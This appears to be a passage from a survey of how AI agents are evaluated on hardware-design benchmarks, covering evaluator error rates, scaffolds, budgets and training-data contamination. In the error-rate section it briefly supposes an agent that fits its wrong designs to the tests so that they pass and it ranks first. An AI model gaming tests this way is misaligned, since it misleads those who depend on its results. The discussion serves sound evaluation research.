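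A broken evaluator can look perfect if it isn't first checked on the unmodified reference design. Bhadra built a program that inserts faults into designs and counts how many the hidden tests catch. When the hidden test files were missing, every faulty design failed with the same set-up error, and the program counted each failure as a caught fault. For one small counter, it reported catching 11 out of 11 faults even though it had run no hidden tests. The program now runs the unmodified reference first and stops if the reference fails.

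About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems for CVDP, and Pinckney and colleagues kept 783 of them (60%) after filtering. Experts reviewed the problems, and the team used a language model to check for missing context, wrong categories, and ambiguous or inconsistent prompts. The team also confirmed that every reference solution passed and that the incomplete starting files failed.

Filtering raised average pass rates by about 3 points on the one-shot problems and 1.5 points on the agent problems. The eight model configurations averaged about 26% on the one-shot coding problems that remained. If the filter removed 40% of the original one-shot coding problems, as it did overall, the models would have passed about 19% of the removed ones. So the filter seems to have removed many problems that models could pass.

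The nine flawed CVDP tasks in *RTL-BenchMT* come from the filtered benchmark, so filtering missed some flaws. Outsiders have trouble finding the rest because CVDP's public release leaves out the reference solutions to keep them out of training data. Without those solutions, Bhadra could not test CVDP's testbenches with inserted faults.

Gou and colleagues ran ChiProgramBench's evaluator on the reference and on an empty submission for each of 18 circuits, in both versions of the task. The reference scored 1 and the empty submission 0 in all 36 cases. They then submitted broken circuits with an output one cycle late, an inverted bit, a write signal stuck at one value, or corrupted internal data. Each broken circuit failed at least one hidden test.

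Most of these faults are easy to detect. For example, almost any test would catch an output that is always a cycle late. But agents can make mistakes that affect only specific inputs. One of Claude Opus 5.5's network circuits mishandled the broadcast address 255.255.255.255, and the hidden tests caught it because 25 of the 169 cases depended on that behaviour. Even if the tests reject every obvious fault, that doesn't show how many of these narrower mistakes they would miss.

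**Seeded defects in AIChipBench.** Wang and colleagues used 12 of the defective designs mentioned earlier while developing their evaluator, which rejected them all. They held back the other 48, six from each of eight families such as wiring, resets and synthesis. The evaluator rejected 43 of those, while the public tests alone rejected three. The five it missed were one wiring fault, one reset fault, one synthesis fault and two violations of safety rules for the control logic. The drop in the rejection rate is small, but it shows why developers should hold some defects back, since they can keep adjusting an evaluator until it catches every defect they know about.

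Bhadra found a stronger version of this problem in his own benchmark, GateTruth. He first reported that all 60 of its testbenches caught at least 95% of inserted faults, including ten he had revised to meet that threshold. But he had excluded 72 faulty designs because he believed they behaved like the originals. When he ran the tests on them, the tests caught 36, so at least those 36 behaved differently. After he corrected this and a second counting error, 46 of the 60 testbenches met the threshold, and seven of the ten revised ones did not.

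### Accepting other correct designs

Evaluator tests often neglect false rejects, because developers need several correct designs that work in different ways. This version of the counter stores the number of steps left before 15:

```verilog
reg [3:0] left;
assign count = 4'd15 - left;
always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset)
        left <= 4'd15;
    else if (left != 4'd0)
        left <= left - 4'd1;
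```

After a reset, `count` goes from 0 to 15 and stays there, as required. But a formal check that starts with every register at 0 would immediately reject this design, because its output would be 15 while the reference's would be 0. Submitting only the reference to the check would not reveal this error.

Wang and colleagues' evaluator accepted all 56 correct designs in their test, but this does not rule out a modest error rate. If the evaluator wrongly rejected 5% of correct designs, it would still accept 56 in a row about 6% of the time. Only eight of the 56 were independent, because the other 48 were repaired versions of the defective designs. If the evaluator wrongly rejected 20% of correct designs, it would still accept all eight about 17% of the time.

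Repeated runs can give different results on the same design and tests. Bhadra found that when many simulations run in parallel, a slow one can hit its time limit, and an evaluator may count the timeout as a detected fault. Run alone, the same simulation may finish without detecting anything. He therefore runs the simulations one at a time, and two full runs gave identical results. Both used the same random seed, so this shows only that the procedure is repeatable. A design like the stopwatch that failed on 21 of 40 seeds would also get the same verdict on every run if the seed stayed fixed.

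### From error rates to a measured score

Let p be the share of an agent's designs that are correct, a the share of wrong designs that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of correct designs that it rejects. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a.

The table shows the result for 1,000 designs if a is 10% and b is 5%.

| True success rate | Correct designs accepted | Wrong designs accepted | Measured rate | Accepted designs that are wrong |
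|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 18.5% | 49% |
| 60% | 570 | 40 | 61.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 855 | 10 | 86.5% | 1% |

The same evaluator nearly doubles the weakest agent's score and lowers the strongest agent's. In the middle row, the errors almost cancel out, so the measured rate looks accurate even though the evaluator misjudged 70 designs.

The last column shows the share of accepted designs that are wrong, which is easy to confuse with the false-accept rate. The evaluator accepts 10% of wrong designs in every row, but the share in the last column ranges from 1% to 49% because weaker agents submit more wrong designs. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues measured this share when they found faults in 13% of the passing CVDP designs that they could compare.

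Suppose the tests reject 5% of correct designs and pass 10% of wrong ones. If two agents face these same error rates, the measured gap between them is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85 times the true gap, so a true lead of 4 points appears as 3.4. If the rates differ between agents, their order can change. An agent with a true success rate of 60% scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61.0%. If a second agent has a true rate of 58%, but 25% of its wrong designs pass because it has fitted them to the tests, it scores 0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.25 = 65.6% and ranks first.

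Errors from flawed tasks are systematic, so more attempts don't average them out. If the tests for five of RTLLM's 50 tasks reject every design that follows the description, an agent that follows every description correctly scores 90%. These false rejections limit the best agents' scores but hardly affect weak agents, which would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

Developers can also estimate the true rate from a measured one, but the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used. In AIChipBench, agents submitted 1,399 designs in the attempts to build a correct accelerator, and the evaluator accepted 1,016 and rejected 383. Suppose it catches 43 of every 48 wrong designs, as it did with the seeded defects, and never rejects a correct one. Then about 428 of the submitted designs would be wrong, and the evaluator would have accepted about 45 of them, or 4% of the 1,016.

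Wang and colleagues later regraded 69 accepted designs, and 45 failed at least one run, which suggests a much higher figure. The harsher conditions of the regrading are one reason. Another likely reason is that agents had already removed the faults that the public tests could find, so the remaining faults were harder to detect than the seeded defects. If so, a correction based on seeded defects will leave the estimated success rate too high.

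Wrong designs from agents may therefore be better test material than invented ones. The CVDP tests that Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues built from such faults rejected 22 of the 31 wrong designs.

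## What besides the model's skill moves the score?

Even with an accurate evaluator, the scaffold, the limits on each attempt and any earlier exposure to the tasks can change a model's score. In AIChipBench, the choice of log excerpt changed the score.

### The scaffold helps some models and hurts others

Yubeaton and colleagues ran five models on CVDP's agentic problems in two ways. In one, the model received all the files in a single prompt and returned its answer as text. In the other, the model had Linux commands, a compiler and a simulator through a basic scaffold, but had to find the files itself and save its answer by editing them.

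| Model | One prompt, no tools | Basic scaffold with tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | −5.0 |
| GPT Codex 5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | +6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | −12.3 |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% | −0.4 |

The scaffold helped two models, hurt two and left one about level, and it moved Gemini from first place to third. The percentages are consistent with a set of 92 problems, which would make each problem worth about 1.1 points. Most of these changes therefore amount to only a few problems. The clearest effect is Kimi's loss of about 11.

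The paper concludes that a simple scaffold often lowers performance. It bases this partly on the fact that all five models scored higher on CVDP's non-agentic problems (58.6% for Gemini). But those are different problems and may be easier, so the table is a better test of the scaffold's effect.

Some runs failed because the scaffold crashed. In one, Gemini wrote a random-number generator, fixed a compile error and started a simulation that printed its output on every cycle. The scaffold returned all of this text to Gemini, and the run ended because the conversation exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens. Gemini could have continued if the scaffold had returned a shorter excerpt of the log.

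The stricter instructions described earlier reduced crashes for all four models that Yubeaton and colleagues tested with them.

| Model | Crashes, basic | Crashes, stricter | Solved, basic | Solved, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1% | 1.7% | 42.4% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.9% | 31.5% | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.1% | 25.0% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 12.0% | 28.3% | 27.2% |

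Three models solved more problems. GLM-4.7 crashed less than half as often but solved one problem fewer, so the extra runs it completed mostly produced wrong designs. Kimi still scored 9 points lower than it did with a single prompt and no tools. Adding Yosys and Verilator to the stricter version changed each score by at most about two points.

When each model runs in a different scaffold, a benchmark compares combinations of model and scaffold. HWE-Bench ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so their scores of 70.7% and 68.1% don't show which model is better at hardware. Wang and colleagues ran all four AIChipBench agents in one scaffold, MathCode. This removes one difference between the agents, but a shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as the basic scaffold did on CVDP.

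### Scaffolds tuned on the tasks

In Seyoum and Mittur's CVDP experiment, a scaffold improved by a second model raised the number of tasks GLM-5.2 solved from 45 to 61 out of 142 (31.7% to 43.0%).

Part of this gain may be specific to those tasks, because the model improving the scaffold could use scores from completed runs to choose the next version, and an earlier search had also used 12 of the 142 tasks. A scaffold can therefore be fitted to a benchmark even if the agent inside it never sees a grade.

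Their other experiments, on 12 debugging tasks from NVIDIA, show how such gains can disappear. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, one new scaffold raised the average score from 0.375 to 0.725 on the four tasks used to select it. But the old and new scaffolds each solved two of the full set of 12 tasks.

An improved scaffold can also fail tasks that the original solved. With Kimi K3, one modified scaffold solved five tasks that the original never solved in five attempts, but failed every attempt at a task that the original always solved. In a larger search, Seyoum and Mittur evaluated 958 scaffolds on 12 tasks. The best scaffold solved four tasks, and all the scaffolds together solved ten. Reporting the best result for each task would therefore give a score of 83%, although no single scaffold scored above 33%.

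### Limits on time, tool calls and tokens

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the budget in a separate AIChipBench experiment. Every attempt started from the same accelerator design for a four-layer language model. The normal limits were 6 hours, 320 tool calls and 180,000 output tokens, and the researchers raised or lowered all three together. They also varied how many decoding steps the design had to compute correctly. Each cell in the table covers 288 attempts by four agents.

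| Required steps | Accepted, normal limits | Accepted, 1.5 times the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 (87.5%) | 247 (85.8%) |
| 4 | 186 (64.6%) | 214 (74.3%) |
| 8 | 162 (56.3%) | 198 (68.8%) |
| 16 | 115 (39.9%) | 169 (58.7%) |

On the 16-step task, the same agents scored 0.3% with half the normal limits, 40% with the normal budget and 59% with a larger one. Under the normal budget, 86 attempts had reached a limit, and the larger budget added 54 accepted designs. With half the normal limits, agents produced just one acceptable design. On the one-step task, they produced 83 with half the normal limits. Only eight attempts at that task had reached a limit under the normal budget, and a larger budget made no clear difference.

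Even with the larger limits, acceptance fell by 27 points from one step to 16, so the budget doesn't explain the whole decline. With more steps, stored errors have more chances to appear. The test suites also grow, from 984 to 1,344 public cases and from 68 to 128 held-out cases.

Agents also scored lower on full-size models when their designs had to be correct for more steps. On tasks based on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2-1B, they succeeded in 558 of 1,024 attempts when the requirement was eight steps and 475 when it was 32, under the same limits. The starting files mattered even more. Agents succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts (58%) when they adapted a working accelerator and 239 of 704 (34%) when they started with little more than module interfaces, across the four full-size models they attempted both ways.

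The agents' ranking also changed with the budget. In the four-layer model experiment, Fable 5.1 had the most accepted designs at half the normal limits and at the normal limits, and Astra 6 had the most at 1.5 times the normal limits. The differences between agents were clearly larger than chance would explain only at the largest budget, so the change of leader is weak evidence about which agent uses time better.

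Sol 5.6 came last in this experiment, although it had the highest acceptance rate in AIChipBench's main correctness tasks. At 16 steps, all four agents ran out of budget about equally often. Sol 5.6 fell behind because the evaluator rejected 63 of its 121 submissions. Of those 63, 50 were still failing public tests whose results the agent had already received. The score therefore also reflects how an agent decides when to submit.

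Limits also affected results in the main tasks. Of 1,888 attempts to build a correct accelerator, 489 (26%) ended at a limit without a submission, more than half of all failures. Of these, 322 ran out of time, 105 out of tool calls and 62 out of output tokens. In one attempt, Sol 5.6 found a fault in the stored values after 2.9 hours and repaired it after 4.3 hours, but reached the six-hour limit before submitting.

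The evaluator doesn't grade unfinished designs in these tasks, so some of the 489 may have been correct. Few probably were, because in the optimisation tasks, where it does grade them, all 377 attempts that reached a limit left a broken design.

### Why time runs out first

Hardware agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. On AIChipBench's 24-layer accelerator, one pass of validation and synthesis takes 162 minutes (131 for validation and 31 for synthesis and timing analysis), so a 12-hour attempt has time for only four full passes. A software agent whose tests took one minute could run them 720 times in that period.

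One successful attempt at this accelerator took 7.25 hours and 168 tool calls. At that pace, an agent would reach the 12-hour limit after about 280 calls, well short of the 420 allowed. This helps explain why time was the most common limit.

Under a time limit, an agent's score can depend on the speed of the computer as well as the agent's skill in deciding when a slow check is worth running. A faster processor, more simulations in parallel or a model provider that returns text more quickly would let an agent do more before the same deadline. Limits on tool calls and tokens avoid this problem, but under them, waiting for slow tools doesn't lower an agent's score.

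A somewhat shorter deadline can change a score substantially. In the feedback experiment, agents given the location of the first wrong stored value had submitted 232 of their 295 accepted designs when three-quarters of the time had passed. Ending the runs then would have cut the acceptance rate from 77% to 60%, assuming the agents worked at the same pace.

Limits may also affect models differently. Abi-Karam and Hao found that in high-level synthesis, the small model gpt-oss-20b used more steps in its successful runs than in its failed ones, while the larger gpt-oss-120b used more steps in its failed runs. A tight step limit would therefore tend to stop the smaller model in runs that would have succeeded, but would mostly cut short the larger model's failures.

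### Have the models seen the answers before?

Benchmark designs and their solutions are often public, so a model may have seen them in training. Researchers rarely have access to the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of this.

Ghorab and colleagues used a measure called Min-K. A language model assigns each token a probability given the text before it. Min-K uses only the tokens in a reference solution that the model finds least likely:

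Min-K = average of log p(token) over the least likely K% of tokens.

Suppose a solution has ten tokens and K is 20, so the score is the average log-probability of the least likely 20% of tokens, which here is two. If those two have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.02. If the model had memorised the code, they might have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.5, which correspond to a typical probability of 0.4. A high score suggests that the model has seen the solution.

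The researchers applied this measure to 11 models from the second half of 2024. RTLLM's reference designs scored higher than NotSoTiny's at every value of K, so the models were more likely to have seen RTLLM.

Ordinary code can also be predictable without being memorised. RTLLM contains many standard circuits, while NotSoTiny's modules come from individual chip projects. Ghorab and colleagues removed the longest modules to make the two sets similar in length, but this doesn't make them equally conventional. Min-K requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and it doesn't measure how much any exposure during training raised a pass rate.

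**Rewritten descriptions.** *RTL-BenchMT* tested whether models depend on a benchmark's exact wording. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task description in four styles, such as a tutorial or a formal specification, without changing its meaning. If a model passes a task with the original text but fails it with a rewritten one, they take that as a sign of overfitting.

CodeV, a model trained specifically on hardware code, had the largest drop, at 9.6%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek dropped slightly, while Llama improved by up to 6.1%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

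CodeV's drop in score shows that its results depend on how the tasks are worded, which matters to anyone who writes specifications differently. It doesn't prove that CodeV had seen the tasks. The model may handle unfamiliar styles poorly in general, and some failures could be random variation between attempts. Running the model four times on the original description would show how often such random failures occur. The test can also miss memorisation, because a model might recognise a familiar circuit from its port names and reproduce the solution even when the surrounding text has changed. Llama's improvement suggests that some rewritten descriptions were clearer than the originals.

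*LiveVerilogEval* (Young, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the behaviour that existing tasks required. For example, a changed task might ask for a 4-bit counter that stops at 11 instead of 15. A model that had memorised the original task would fail if it still wrote 15.

The system starts with designs from VerilogEval and RTLLM. A language model proposes faults, creates variants of the designs with those faults, and writes descriptions that specify the altered behaviour as correct. The model then tries to rebuild each variant from its description, and a formal tool compares the results to help decide which descriptions to keep. The first version has 73 tasks based on 23 designs.

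Young and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on these tasks than on the originals. They also measured how closely each model's answers resembled the reference code. One measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct tokens two programs share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. GPT-5's Jaccard similarity was 52.9% on VerilogEval, 39.9% on RTLLM and 29.4% on the new tasks.

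This pattern could come from memorisation or from several other causes. VerilogEval's solutions average only 17 lines, so two independent correct answers will share many of their tokens, while wrong answers tend to look less like the reference. The new tasks may also be harder because they ask for circuits with no practical purpose, so a fall in the pass rate could reflect that difficulty as well as the loss of any memorised answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote most of the descriptions and checked them before being tested.

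**New designs.** New releases of NotSoTiny, such as 26-07, which followed the original 25-12, limit memorisation but can change the difficulty. In the original release, gpt-oss-120b solved 7.4% of the tasks from one Tiny Tapeout production run and 31.8% of those from another. Replacing some runs with others could therefore change a model's score considerably, even if none of the designs were in its training data. A fair comparison between models has to use the same release.

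### When every task has been solved

An easy benchmark can also hide differences in skill. gpt-oss-120b solved all of Abi-Karam and Hao's high-level synthesis tasks within ten attempts, so a stronger model could only tie with it on that measure. Its success rate on single attempts was above 90%, which leaves less than ten percentage points for a stronger model to gain.

The perfect score shows that an open model with a compiler can solve these tasks, but not how well it would handle a complete accelerator. The agents had the testbench while they worked, which made 100% easier to reach, as it did for HORIZON. The designs also come from public collections, one dating from 2008, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Abi-Karam and Hao conclude that the benchmark needs harder designs.

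### What a report has to state

Two scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47.6% and GLM-5.2's 43.0% are both CVDP results for agents with tools, but Gemini's score covers only agentic problems, while just 49 of GLM-5.2's 142 tasks came from that part of the benchmark. Seyoum and Mittur also used the newer version 1.1.0. Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* lists a move to stable versions of the open-source tools as one of the changes in that version.

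Wang and colleagues specify a record that should accompany every AIChipBench attempt. Adapted to hardware benchmarks in general, it would cover these points:

| What to state | Details that can change the score |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Benchmark version, task list and any tasks left out |
| Model | Exact version, sampling settings and reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | Version, prompts and tools, and which tasks its developers used to tune it |
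| Starting point | Files supplied, including any working design |
| Feedback | Form of the log excerpt, and whether grading results reach the agent |
| Budget | Limits on time, tool calls and tokens, and how unfinished attempts count |
| Computer and tools | Processor, memory, simulator and synthesis versions, and target chip |
| Grading | Required checks, number of attempts and formula for the score |
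| Outcomes | Result of each check and the reason each attempt ended |

Two reports can be useful together even if they don't match on every row. If they differ only in the scaffold, for example, the gap between their scores measures the scaffold's effect. If they differ in the model, the scaffold and the time limit, nobody can tell which of the three caused the gap.

A report also has to state how uncertain its score is. Wang and colleagues gave all four agents the same 472 task instances, and any two agents had different outcomes on about 35% of them. They estimate that this many instances gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight points. Many hardware benchmarks have fewer than 200 tasks, so a gap of three or four points between two models may be due to chance even when everything in the table matches.
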